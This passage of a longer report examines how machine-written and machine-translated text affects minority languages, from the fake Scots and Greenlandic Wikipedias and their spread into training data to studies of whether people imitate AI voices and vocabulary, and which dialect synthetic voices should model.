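Reports differ on how much the editor wrote. The Vice reporter Edward Ongweso Jr., quoted in Daring Fireball's *Most of Scottish Wikipedia Was Written by an American* (2020), reported well over 23,000 articles and 200,000 edits. DIGIT gave around 27,000 articles and 100,000 edits. The online magazine Input reported more than 60,000 articles, which is too high, because the whole edition had about 55,000 in 2018. The other two counts would be 42 to 49 per cent of that total. Blaschke, Schütze and Plank (2023),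 in *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects*, put the share at half, but they include articles the editor only changed.

Verdict, another news site, reported that the editor translated English articles one word at a time, not always correctly, but thought the editor was acting in good faith. The articles had English grammar and sentence structure with Scots words inserted. Input quoted one that described a village as "larger than a hamlet but smawer than a toun". "Toun" is a real Scots word, but the phrase follows the English exactly. Input also found that the editor rarely used words that exist only in Scots, and often misused them. Robert McColl Millar, a linguist at the University of Aberdeen, found very limited knowledge of either modern or older Scots in the articles.

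The problem took seven years to become widely known, perhaps partly because many readers already thought written Scots looked comical and so were unlikely to notice when it was fake. A newspaper's literary editor had called the site a parody in 2008, five years before the American editor arrived. By 2014 a Wikipedia editor had proposed closing the edition, mistakenly believing it was a practical joke.

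After the story broke, Scots speakers and editors from other parts of Wikipedia reviewed the site and deleted most of the editor's articles. The edition shrank to about 40,000 articles in 2021 and had 34,043 in late 2026.

### Copies that the repair didn't reach

Deleting an article doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it. Blaschke, Schütze and Plank point out that Google trained multilingual BERT, a model for about 100 languages including Scots, on Wikipedia in 2019, before the clean-up. They advise caution with any data or tool made from the Scots Wikipedia before autumn 2020. Later collections such as FineWeb2, which draws on web snapshots going back to 2013, could also contain the old pages.

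The survey doesn't test whether the text made multilingual BERT worse at Scots. The damage could be modest, because BERT models label text rather than write it, and fake Scots shares many words with the real language. A model that generates text would do more harm if it presented English sentences with a few altered words as Scots.

Standard cleaning software probably wouldn't have caught the fake articles. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) removed characters from the wrong alphabet and identical or near-identical articles from every edition except English. The fake Scots used the right alphabet, and articles on different topics wouldn't be near-identical. A language identifier, a program that guesses which language a text is in, might not help either. Most identifiers that cover all of Wikipedia's languages were trained partly on Wikipedia, so one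 trained on the old Scots edition would have learned to label the editor's English as Scots. When Tatariya and colleagues used an identifier to remove English, it also removed genuine text in some creoles and pidgins, including Naija (Nigerian Pidgin).

### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is the official language of Greenland and has between 50,000 and 60,000 speakers. An official body, Oqaasileriffik, sets its spelling and approves new words. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the reasons that a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee gave on 12 September 2025 for closing the edition. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-translated text, first from experimental Greenlandic programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, often contained nonsense that "could misrepresent the language".

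The edition's only active administrator, Kenneth Wehr, had studied Greenlandic and had to find and delete such text. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, an account of the language's marginal position, reports that Wehr found many pages that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had made with translation tools. The pages looked like Greenlandic to outsiders, but they contained meaningless words, bad grammar and absurd factual claims, and were often unreadable or wrong to anyone who could read the language.

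The committee concluded that there was a risk of harm to the language, but it reported no existing harm. It also gave weight to the lack of editors and to what seemed a negative attitude to the project in Greenland. The Scots edition had faults on a larger scale, but Scots had enough speakers to repair them. However, Tatariya and colleagues put 113 of the languages with the fewest resources in their top quality group, which suggests that even a small group of committed editors can keep an edition in good condition.

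Closing the edition won't necessarily keep its text out of training data. The committee moved any remaining content to the Incubator, Wikimedia's public test area for new editions, and developers may already have older copies.

### From one model to the next

The Greenlandic pages show how a loop could start. A translation program trained on little Greenlandic produces a bad article, and somebody who can't read the language publishes it. A web crawler then copies the article into a collection of text, and a language identifier labels it Greenlandic because the words look right. A model trained on the collection learns the mistakes, and people use that model to write more articles.

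Some of the usual safeguards are weaker for small languages. The developers of Apertus trained it on FineWeb2. For 20 languages they classed as high-resource, such as German and Danish, they kept only the documents with the best quality scores, either the top 10 or the top 33 per cent. For all other languages they chose documents at random, so a nonsensical page was as likely to be chosen as a good one.

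How far errors build up depends on how much of the new text comes from machines. Suppose that each new model trains only on the latest text, and that a share m of this text comes from the previous model while people write the rest without invented forms. Let s be the share of words in the previous model's training data that are invented. The model reproduces these and also garbles a share e of the words that were right. In the next round, the share of invented words is

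s′ = m × (s + e × (1 − s))

With e at 5 per cent and a clean start, the share of invented words develops like this.

| Machine share of new text | After one round | After three rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 100% |

The errors level off below 5 per cent as long as people write half the new text, and they take over completely only if people stop writing. Greenlandic Wikipedia had one or two Greenlandic contributors in 20 years, so it was closer to the case where people stop writing than to the case where they write half.

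Real developers also keep older text, which slows the build-up of errors, and better translation software would lower e. But the example assumes that people never copy the machines' mistakes. If they did, human text would no longer limit the errors.

Some developers choose to train directly on a model's output, as with the machine-translated Welsh chat data, or plan to do so, as with machine-made Basque dialect text. They at least know which text a machine wrote and can ask speakers to check some of it.

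### What researchers have measured

Researchers have found a lot of machine-made text in some smaller languages, though they have measured different things. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, matched 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages with their translations elsewhere on the web. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. Sentences that appeared in eight or more languages had worse translations, scoring 68.3 on an automatic quality measure against 74.5 for those in only two. The researchers conclude that machines translated most of these widely translated sentences, probably from low-quality English articles written to earn advertising money.

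Their evidence is weakest for the smallest languages. They measured translation quality only between English, French, German, Japanese and Chinese, and couldn't calculate the translated share of all text for the 36 smallest of their 90 languages. The web pages date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT's release. The researchers don't expect the pattern to hold for languages that translation software didn't support.

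*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) gives more recent figures for Wikipedia. Its authors checked 889 articles for signs that a bot (an automated account) or Wikipedia's own translation tool had created them, or that bots had made most of the recent edits. They flagged 13.3 per cent overall and 41.5 per cent in Swahili (44 of 106 articles), but 7 per cent or less in most European editions. The figures show how articles were produced, but a person may have corrected a machine translation before publishing it. The authors identified bots only by usernames ending in "bot".

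Tatariya and colleagues' cleaning removed 29 per cent of all non-English Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them close copies of other articles. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, was among the worst cases. Bots had created an estimated 99 per cent of its 6.1 million articles. Much of this text describes places using a formula in which only the names and numbers change. It can be grammatical, but a model trained on it will still learn a very narrow Cebuano.

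The same researchers trained small models on the raw and the cleaned editions, then tested how well they sorted texts by topic. Cleaning raised the Cebuano score by 12 points. It lowered the score for Acehnese, spoken in Indonesia, by 12 points, because that edition had only 13,000 articles and cleaning removed more than half of them. But when the team started from a model already trained on other languages, cleaning raised the Acehnese score by 8 points. A developer with very little text may therefore do better to start from a larger multilingual model than to keep bad pages just to have more text.

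*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers the whole web. In August 2026, AI had written or edited text on 32.8 per cent of pages only in English, 20.2 per cent of pages that combined English with another language, and 17.0 per cent of pages only in other languages. The share for pages that combined languages had been growing by about 9 points a year. The non-English figure mostly reflects large languages such as Russian and German, so the share in Irish or Greenlandic could be far higher or lower.

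None of these studies traces an invented word from one model's output, through a published page, into the next model's writing. The fear that this loop is already making models worse at Scots or Greenlandic is therefore unconfirmed, but it is reasonable because each step is known to occur somewhere.

### Invented forms and majority dialects

The nonsense on Greenlandic Wikipedia is a different problem from the Munster bias in Lane's Irish voice. People do speak Munster Irish, so the remedy there is to keep the Munster recordings, which are good data, and record more speakers of the other dialects.

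Developers should not try to balance a form that no speaker uses, because its fair share is zero. In the earlier example with a 70/30 split, a developer should protect form B if people in one region use it and delete it if only a translation program does. Frequency alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because the counts are the same in both.

Greenlandic could have both problems. About 44,000 people speak West Greenlandic, the dialect on which the official language is based, while about 3,000 speak East Greenlandic and 800 the northern dialect. A model trained on flawless text in the official language would still work badly for East Greenlanders, who would need recordings and texts of their own. A careless clean-up could make things worse for them if it treated every departure from the official language as a machine error.

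Scots is harder to check because it has no single official spelling. An unfamiliar form might come from Shetland or from the American editor, and a reviewer from Glasgow might not know which. Finding out who wrote a page is easier because Wikipedia records the account behind every edit. Reviewers could use those records to find the editor's articles without judging each word. Web collections seldom keep authors' names, but they often keep each page's address and date, so a developer could leave out Scots Wikipedia pages from before the clean-up.

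Some invented forms, such as the coinages that new speakers of Breton use, belong to a language. A machine's mistake could become established in the same way if enough learners picked it up and used it with each other. Deleting the original page would not remove it from the language after that.

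## Do people come to speak like the machines they use?

A machine's mistake enters a language only if people start using it. Similarly, however often a synthetic voice repeats a Munster ending, it sets a new prestige norm only if people come to treat that ending as better and move towards it. There is much less research on whether people adopt machines' speech patterns than on what the machines produce.

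### Duolingo's Irish voices

Duolingo, a language-learning app, added an Irish course in August 2014 and reportedly had 2.3 million learners within two years. That is about 32 times the number of people who speak Irish daily outside education in the Republic, though many people who start a course soon stop. The Duolingo figures come from *You Won't Become Fluent in Irish With Duolingo*, published by Let's Learn Irish, which sells live Irish classes and so has an interest in the app's faults. It is also the only source for when AI voices replaced most of the native speakers' recordings, which it puts between 2022 and 2023. It reports complaints that the new voices mispronounce words and lack an authentic dialect.

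In Aftermath's 2025 article *I Didn't Think It Was Possible, But They're Making Duolingo Worse*, Riley MacLeod, a journalist learning Irish who doesn't sell language courses, dreads the listening exercises because the voices mangle words so badly that it is often impossible to tell what they are. A learner can tell that the speech is hard to understand, but not which sounds are wrong.

Duolingo's public statements don't explain the decision. MacLeod was responding to a message in which the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff that the company would be "AI-first" and would accept occasional small losses of quality to move faster. The quoted passages concern lessons and staffing, and date from at least a year after the voices reportedly changed. A spokesperson had told Gizmodo (2024) that AI generated some course content but that human experts were still very involved. Kevin Lenzo describes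 recording 6,000 sentences to cover the sounds that learners need, in an account published by Microsoft, which supplied the technology for Duolingo's character voices. It is unclear whether the Irish voices received similar care.

The human recordings had critics too. During the course's public testing in August 2014, learners on an Irish-language forum called the speaker's voice disappointing. The course's contributors replied that they had no part in choosing it.

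Nobody appears to have measured how Duolingo's Irish learners speak. Let's Learn Irish cites a study in which Duolingo users made gains in reading and listening comparable to those of university students, but the study didn't assess speaking. The case shows that a company can change the voice a great many learners hear, but not whether any of them come to sound like it.

### Imitation in the laboratory

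People often come to speak more like whoever they are talking to, and experiments show that they do this with machines too. In *Phonetic accommodation to natural and synthetic voices* (Gessinger, Raveh and colleagues, 2021), 56 native German speakers read short sentences aloud, repeated sentences after a voice, and then read the first set again. Twenty-one heard human voices, 18 heard synthetic voices assembled from recorded fragments, and 17 heard synthetic voices generated by a statistical model.

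The sentences contained sounds that vary by region. Some Germans end "Essig" ("vinegar") with an "ich" sound and others with "ik". The researchers noted which form each person used and then mostly played the other. In all three groups, the number of pronunciations that matched the voice rose by about 30 per cent during the repetition task and fell afterwards.

When people repeated after human voices, their pronunciation of the vowel "ä" moved 70 points closer to those voices on the study's measure of distance between vowels. It moved 33 points closer for people who heard the statistical voices and didn't move for those who heard the assembled voices. In the second reading, straight after the task, the statistical-voice group was no closer than at the start. The human-voice group was still 33 points closer, although chance could explain that difference.

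These voices were old-fashioned. Listeners gave them average naturalness scores between 2.6 and 4.3 out of 8, compared with 5.5 and 6.2 for the human voices, so a current voice might have more influence.

How people regard a voice also seems to affect how much they imitate it. In *Imitating Siri*, Cohn, Ferenc Segedin and Zellou had ten Americans repeat 12 words after two human voices and two Siri voices. Thirty listeners then judged whether each repetition sounded closer to the voice being repeated than the speaker's earlier reading did. The speakers imitated the Siri voices less than the human ones, and they didn't imitate the female Siri voice at all.

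In *Comparing alignment toward American, British, and Indian English text-to-speech (TTS) voices* (2023), 46 young American women talked to six synthetic voices, two for each accent. Their speech moved towards the Indian voices and away from the American ones, even though the American accent resembled their own. They had rated the American voices as the least friendly, intelligent and natural, but the ratings didn't predict imitation once the researchers had accounted for accent, so liking may not explain the shift. The Indian voices were also furthest from the women's own speech, which left more room to move towards them.

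The same paper describes an experiment in which Irish speakers of English named pictures with a partner who had an Irish or an American voice. They chose American words more often with the American voice, and it made no difference whether the partner was a person or a computer.

Children also adapt their speech to computer partners. *Investigating syntactic priming cumulative effects in MT-human interaction* cites research in which children changed several features of their speech by 10 to 50 per cent. The largest changes were in pauses and loudness, which do little to distinguish one dialect from another.

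None of these experiments examined how participants spoke in daily life afterward. Székely, Miniota and Hejná (2025), in *Will AI shape the way we speak?*, regard short-term adaptation to AI voices as established, but note that most studies do not test whether a person's ordinary speech changes after repeated exposure.

### ChatGPT's words in spoken English

Vocabulary provides better evidence of change outside the laboratory. Written text is hard to interpret because a writer may have pasted in a machine's words. Fortune (2025) reported on a Cornell University study suggesting that AI was making Indian English speakers' writing sound more American, but this doesn't show that the writers would use the American forms on their own. Researchers have therefore turned to unscripted talk.

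*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; later extended with recordings up to April 2026) analyses 737,083 hours of English-language podcasts. The researchers trained a classifier to keep only spontaneous conversation. To find the words that ChatGPT favours, they had OpenAI's models edit human texts and checked which words became more common.

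They then estimated how often people would have used each favoured word without ChatGPT. To do this, they combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a mixture whose use had followed the same trend as the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the mixture predicts that 100 episodes a month will contain "delve" and 144 do, the word is 44 per cent above its expected level. The estimates for "delve" were as follows.

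| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Six months to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all subjects | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, "delve" was 7 per cent below its expected level in the first period. The rise in its use was therefore concentrated among people likely to use ChatGPT or read its output. Its use later fell as the public learned to associate the word with AI, and newer OpenAI models also used it much less.

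Other words have lasted better. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common. The researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates and found practically no change, so it is unlikely that the words were simply following an older trend. The evidence covers only English-speaking podcast hosts and their guests, and ChatGPT may also have influenced how often people used the comparison words.

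Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but weaker pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly on science and technology. They compared equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common (five significantly) and six became less common (two significantly). The weighted average frequency of the 20 words rose by about 23 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for their synonyms.

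The study didn't estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. "Align" may have risen because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. The mix of podcasts also changed, with Lex Fridman's long interviews supplying about 21 per cent of the words in the earlier period and 31 per cent in the later one. The counts were also small. "Delve" rose by 47 per cent, but only from roughly 30 uses to 50, and the increase wasn't significant.

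Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gives firmer evidence of cause. They recruited 496 native English speakers online to play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that wrote its messages. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup". When the players described pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and the figures were 58 and 23 per cent. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

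A Welsh learner who knows both "llefrith" and "llaeth" for "milk" faces the same kind of choice, and a chatbot that always wrote "llaeth" could plausibly lead them to use that word. But the effect in the experiment lasted minutes and was about as large as the effect people have on each other in conversation. The next person who says "llefrith" to the learner might reverse it. Changing a word is also much easier than changing an accent, and the podcast studies measured only words.

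### Glasgow teenagers and *EastEnders*

Television is an older example of how a distant voice can affect an accent. In the 1990s, more and more teenagers in Glasgow began to say "fink" for "think" and to replace the "l" in words like "milk" with a vowel. Both are features of Cockney, the working-class speech of London. In *Television can also be a factor in language change*, Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues asked why these features were spreading so fast in a city some 550 kilometres from London.

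*Some data on TV and accent change* (Stuart-Smith, 2007) describes a study of 36 working-class adolescents and 12 adults, with two age groups followed over two years. The team recorded word lists and spontaneous speech, and used questionnaires, interviews, diaries and a mock quiz show. In four of the groups, speakers pronounced between 46 and 66 per cent of "th" sounds as "f".

Several factors helped explain who used the new sounds. Stuart-Smith's *Investigating the role of TV in accent change* (2006) found robust links to engagement with *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London, and to opportunities to meet people from southern England. Székely and colleagues say the link to the show is with psychological engagement with its characters, which is different from hours watched.

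The teenagers didn't seem to be copying an accent they admired. According to a summary by Stoyle (2014), they found the Cockney of *EastEnders* neither cool nor tough, and described the accent of Phil Mitchell, one of the show's tough characters, as "posh". Both sounds were spreading before the 1990s, and Stoyle concludes that television can strengthen and speed up changes already under way.

The study was correlational, so teenagers who already talked this way may have been more drawn to the programme. If television did have an effect, a synthetic voice might speed up dialect levelling, the loss of differences between dialects, where speakers are already converging. It would probably do less to spread a form that nobody around the listener uses. Székely and colleagues expect talking machines to have more influence than television because they reply, but nobody has tested this over months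 or years.

### Changing one's speech to be understood

A machine can also push people to change their accents by failing to understand them. Black Americans told the researcher Zion Mengesha and colleagues that they changed how they spoke to get better results from voice technology. The Norwegian pupils did the same when they had to speak like people from Kristiansand to dictate their schoolwork. In these cases people move towards the forms the recogniser accepts, whatever they think of those forms.

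Mengesha's team relied on people's own accounts of their speech, which don't show whether they kept the changes when talking to friends. People may have a separate way of talking to machines. *Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments* (Cohn and Zellou, 2021) compared how 53 people spoke to Alexa and to a human. The rhythm and melody of their speech differed, but they made similar adjustments to be understood by both. The participants were a general sample, so the study can't show how speakers of a poorly recognised dialect adapt.

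Many dialect speakers already switch to standard speech at work and back to dialect at home, and people who adapt to a machine could do the same. Laurence White, a speech scientist at Newcastle University, told Verdict that devices that failed to understand an accent might change it in the long run if people spoke only to devices. He thought the risk was limited as long as people kept talking to each other.

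The pressure would be stronger in a classroom. If a teacher relied on a pronunciation app that marked Gaeltacht children down, as Lane's scorer could, the children would have the kind of reason to change how they speak that Haugen thought people need before they accept a norm.

### Who is most exposed

The evidence suggests that fluent speakers temporarily imitate a machine's sounds and that its words spread modestly, though people later drop some of them. The effect could be much larger for learners of a minority language, because they have no established pronunciation to return to. A German who copies "ik" for a few minutes can go back to the "ich" they have always used, but an app's pronunciation of "dúnfaidh" ("will close") may be the first one a beginner in Irish learns.

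The rise and fall of "delve" supports the same conclusion. English speakers could drop the word because they knew "explore" and "examine" and had read in newspapers that it sounded like AI. A learner who has heard only one Irish voice can't tell which of its sounds are dialect, which are standard and which are errors. A native speaker could point out the errors, but few learners know one.

Learners may also copy less than this reasoning implies. Many read Irish words with English sounds whatever voice they hear, and someone who only taps answers on a screen may hardly speak at all. When learners have better examples to follow, how much they hear of one variety doesn't settle how they speak. The young Breton speakers in Jouitteau's study had picked up dialect features although much of the Breton around them was the standard. A child who uses an app for 15 minutes a day but spends the rest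 of the school day with an Irish-speaking teacher probably learns more pronunciation from the teacher.

The effect of machines is hard to separate from that of schools and broadcasters, which have spread a common form of Basque since the late 1970s. Breton's new norm arose without machines. If young Basques sound more like the standard in 2035 than they do today, schooling alone could explain it. No published study appears to have tested whether synthetic voices change the speech of children or adult learners in Irish, Welsh or Basque. Nor does any appear to have studied radio and television in those languages as Stuart-Smith's team did in Glasgow.

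### A study that could settle it

According to Anderson and colleagues, stronger evidence would require researchers to follow the same speakers over time, record how much AI-generated language they encounter and how they use AI, and track their word choices. Random assignment would make the study more convincing, because people who choose to use a voice app may differ from those who don't.

Irish would suit an experiment of this kind. Researchers could give adult beginners the same app with an Ulster, Connacht or Munster voice, assigned at random, and then compare how they pronounce the ending of "dúnfaidh", which differs in all three dialects. ABAIR builds its synthetic voices from recordings of native speakers, so half of each group could hear the original speaker instead. If both halves changed equally, the effect would come from the dialect they heard, whether or not the voice was synthetic.

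The learners would describe pictures to a person, with the app switched off, at the start, after six months of use, and six months after stopping. Transcribers who didn't know which voice each learner had heard would note the endings. The researchers would also ask learners which pronunciation they thought was better, because a habit picked up from an app isn't a prestige norm unless people value it. The researchers would need to record each learner's contact with native speakers and the dialect of any teacher.

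Suppose that 20 per cent of learners would mostly use the Munster ending, "hig", anyway, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 30 per cent among those who hear the Munster voice. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect, the number of learners needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

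A study in schools would need more participants, because pupils in a class share a teacher and tend to sound alike. If differences between classes accounted for a tenth of the variation, and each class had 20 pupils, each group would need 2.9 times as many participants, or about 840 pupils in 42 classes. It would also be hard to justify giving Gaeltacht children a voice from another region for an experiment.

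Finding adults would be easier. An app with as many Irish learners as Duolingo could assign voices at random to new users who agreed to take part. The expensive part would be recording them talking with other people, in some cases a year after they started.

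## Whose speech should the machine copy?

The choice of voice matters most to learners, who are least able to question it. Developers could copy the codified standard, traditional speakers, everyone who now uses the language, or each individual user. Linguists and speakers argued over much the same options for schools, radio and grammar books long before machines could talk.

### The codified standard

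The practical case for a standard language is that people from different regions can understand it, officials can work in it and pupils everywhere can learn from the same books. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) make much the same case in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* before criticising it.

Some defenders also see a standard as fairer. According to Woolard (2005), in *Language and Identity Choice in Catalonia*, people respect a way of speaking either for its authenticity, because it seems the genuine voice of a particular community and place, or for its anonymity, because it seems to belong to nobody in particular and so anyone may use it. The linguist Ángel López García made the case for anonymity in a 1985 book about Spanish. In his account, Spanish began as a common language with its origins "everywhere and nowhere", so it makes no sense to speak of its native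 speakers, and nobody owns it more than anybody else.

Basque learners have good reason to want a machine that speaks the standard. *New speakers* (Pujolar, 2019) sketches Ione, who lives near Bilbao, grew up with Spanish-speaking parents and learned Basque at school. She speaks Batua, the Basque standard, to her children and knows none of the local dialects. A machine that spoke Batua would sound more like Ione's family than one that spoke only the dialect of a nearby valley.

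The main objection to a standard is that it belongs to no community. Woolard retells the story of a Corsican who rejected a proposed common form of the language as "a nowhere Corsican" because it came from no recognisable region. A standard may also be less neutral than it seems. Woolard lists Batua among the languages whose planners tried to avoid any one group's speech, but it still favoured speakers of the Central dialects. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called it "misrecognition" when people accept a standard's authority and overlook whose speech it came from.

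Defenders can reply that newcomers need a language that belongs to nobody. In the late 1980s Woolard visited a class in a mainly Spanish-speaking, working-class school in Barcelona. The teacher said that choosing to speak Catalan showed whether someone felt Catalan or Spanish. The students disagreed, and one said she didn't want to give up either identity. They planned to use Catalan at university, where they expected it to be the normal public language. This only partly supports the reply, because the young people from Spanish-speaking homes whom Woolard found using Catalan this way were middle class or above.

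Standard Irish covers only writing, so it doesn't help determine how an Irish voice should pronounce words. In *The perception of Standard Irish as a prestige target variety*, Ó hIfearnáin and Ó Murchadha trace this difficulty to the 19th-century revival. Revivalists wanted a unified national language but were also committed to "the speech of the people", which differed from region to region.

Even the written standard could allow more variety. *The efficacy of unitary and polynomic models of standardisation* (Ó Murchadha, 2016) compares a single norm with a "polynomic" model, which recognises several norms as equally correct. A review of written Irish leaned towards plurality, but a more uniform version prevailed. Ó Murchadha finds that political, practical and teaching problems hamper both models. Software could remove one practical problem, since a spelling checker can accept three forms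 of a word as easily as one, though a program that writes text still has to pick one each time.

### Traditional speakers

Many young people in the Gaeltacht say learners should copy traditional speakers. *Converging and diverging stances on target varieties in collateral languages* reports group interviews with 80 teenagers at Gaeltacht schools in Munster. One called the local speech "richer and more natural". Another said new speakers lacked the right sounds. A third thought learners should live in the Gaeltacht for three to six months rather than take a night class in Dublin.

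Traditional speakers also make distinctions that other speakers are losing. They end "rothar" ("bicycle") and "rothair" ("bicycles") with different kinds of "r", and the difference marks the plural. Many younger speakers use an English "r" in both, so the two words sound the same. A synthetic voice built from traditional speakers would let learners hear the difference.

The objection to copying traditional speakers is that they are few and can be hard to follow. In Ireland, the people who use the dialects in their older form were mostly born before the 1960s. The last reputed native speaker of Manx, the related language of the Isle of Man, died in 1974, so learners there can hear traditional speakers only in recordings. One learner enjoyed the recordings but found some accents "too thick for beginners to follow".

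High standards can also drive people away. In *Purism vs. compromise in language revitalization and language revival*, Dorian (1994) argues that conservative attitudes to loanwords and grammar often hamper revitalization. For example, the severe purism of older Nahuatl speakers in Mexico can discourage younger ones. Dorian thinks some compromise in a language's structure may improve its chances of survival, and cites a successful Irish-speaking community on Shaw's Road in Belfast.

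Traditional speakers don't provide a single model either. In *Authority and innovation in language variation*, Ó Murchadha asked 262 pupils aged 15 to 19, at five schools serving the Munster Gaeltacht, to rank six kinds of Irish from 1 (best) to 6. Local Irish came first, with an average of 1.89. Ulster Irish came last with 4.36, just behind the Irish of immersion schools outside the Gaeltacht, with 4.20. A traditional voice from Donegal, in Ulster, would therefore have little appeal for these pupils.

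Scarcity of speakers is less of a problem for a synthetic voice than for a school that needs teachers, since one woman in An Rinn recorded 11 hours of usable speech in a month. Learners can also replay a recording as often as they like. Dorian's warning is about how people judge each other's speech, so it applies much more directly to a program that marks pronunciation than to a voice that only speaks traditional Irish.

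### Everyone who uses the language now

O'Rourke, Pujolar and Ramallo (2015), in *New speakers of minority languages*, question whether native speakers should be the model. Linguists have long relied on native speakers to decide what is correct, but have never agreed on who counts as one. Dialect researchers looked for authentic speech in older, rural men who had learned the language from their families. O'Rourke and colleagues consider this figure an abstraction that came from 19th-century nationalism. They also point out that new speakers of Irish have long outnumbered traditional native speakers. In the 2011 census, fewer than a third of the people who used Irish daily outside education lived in the Gaeltacht.

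Some new speakers reject the traditional model. Muiris, a proficient speaker from outside the Gaeltacht, said that students were expected to sound as if they came from there. He argued that no other Western culture expects people to talk like country dwellers in order to speak the prestige variety. Some Manx learners argued that English on the Isle of Man has changed greatly in a century, so Manx would have changed too if people had kept speaking it.

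Other new speakers are less sure of their standing. *New speakers and processes of new speakerness across time and space* (O'Rourke and Pujolar, 2015) introduces research on new speakers of Scottish Gaelic in cities such as Glasgow and Edinburgh. These speakers accept that their Gaelic may be less authentic than that of the traditional areas, but they know that the language's future depends largely on them.

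Ó Murchadha's experiment suggests that young Gaeltacht speakers respect newer kinds of Irish more than they admit. Before the ranking task, the pupils heard 11 fifteen-second clips of women speaking on the radio and rated the speakers' personalities without knowing that the study was about language. They then learned its purpose and rated how good each speaker's Irish was. On all the scales below, 1 is the most favourable score and 7 the least.

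| Average rating | Traditional local speech | Local youth speech | Speech from outside the Gaeltacht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks good Irish (purpose known) | 2.35 | 2.40 | 3.01 |
| Trustworthy (purpose hidden) | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.36 |
| Intelligent (purpose hidden) | 3.76 | 2.85 | 3.02 |
| Interesting (purpose hidden) | 4.51 | 3.31 | 3.05 |
| Fashionable (purpose hidden) | 4.75 | 3.37 | 3.16 |

Traditional speech came last on all eight personality scales. Ó Murchadha links this to young people in the Gaeltacht moving away from it. However, most traditional speakers are over 50, and teenagers may find an older woman unfashionable whatever her dialect. The study also used a single clip from a Dublin station to represent everyone outside the Gaeltacht, so the pupils may simply have liked that speaker.

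The objection to copying current usage is that current usage includes patterns carried over from English. To stress "my" in "that's my book", traditional speakers add an ending, "mo leabharsa", but some new speakers just say "mo" more loudly, as in English. They may also use "rachann" for "goes", formed from the future tense, instead of the standard "téann". One critic whom Ó Murchadha quotes wrote that a new expression of this kind "stinks of Anglicism". Traditional speakers are also a minority, so a machine trained on all current speech would follow the majority instead.

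Supporters can reply that languages survive such changes. Dorian gives the example of English, which remained fully usable after intense contact restructured it following the Norman Conquest. Merged sounds, such as those in "rothar" and "rothair", rarely cause confusion because the context usually makes the meaning clear. Young Gaeltacht speakers also use "rachann", so these patterns are not limited to learners. This is a good reason for software to recognize the newer forms, but a weaker reason to teach them to beginners, who will hear them anyway.

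The Catalan government's 2005 language campaign had a mascot called la Queta, a set of wind-up plastic teeth that sang in childish, noticeably non-native Catalan to show people that mistakes didn't matter. The mascot was poorly received at first, especially by committed speakers. A machine with a learner's accent might likewise reassure beginners but annoy the people they hope to talk to.

*Accommodation or rejection?* (Coughlan, 2021) analyses teenagers' stories about meetings between new speakers of Irish and Gaeltacht locals, and relates them to two conflicting ideas of legitimate Irish that the state has promoted.

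### Each user's own variety

A machine could avoid choosing one variety by adapting to each person. Smith and colleagues note that current technology could in theory support many varieties without making everyone converge on one. In their view, a machine that doesn't answer in a user's variety gives that user worse service than speakers of the standard get, and further pushes the variety out of public life. One of the Munster teenagers, Eibhlís, similarly advised young people in other Gaeltacht areas to keep their own dialects.

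General-purpose chatbots have been poor at matching their users' varieties of English. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT answered people who wrote in eight non-standard varieties. Its answers had at least 84 per cent fewer features of each variety than the users' own text, and at least 96 per cent fewer for Scottish, Jamaican and Singaporean English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

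The obstacle is a shortage of data. Lane found only minutes of suitable speech even for Ulster as a whole in the main open collection of Irish recordings. No developer will ever have hours of speech from every parish and age group. A weak attempt at someone's own dialect could also mix it with others. Some users, such as a beginner who has said only a few words, have no settled variety to copy.

Developers need less data if they let users pick the closest of a few dialect voices, as ABAIR does. The voice won't fully match each person's own variety, but a nearby Donegal accent serves a Donegal speaker much better than having only Munster Irish.

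### When a machine's dialect becomes mimicry

A machine can reproduce a dialect accurately and still offend the people who speak it. Smith and colleagues discuss AAVE and the critics who call white people's adoption of Black speech "linguistic minstrelsy", after the stage shows in which white performers caricatured Black people. A language model lets anyone adopt the dialect without knowing any of its speakers. The researchers describe a popular "Gen Z Translator" built on ChatGPT that often produces AAVE and presents it as youth slang. They also mention Russian misinformation bots that posed as Black people online. Technology companies profit from the dialect, while its speakers may get nothing.

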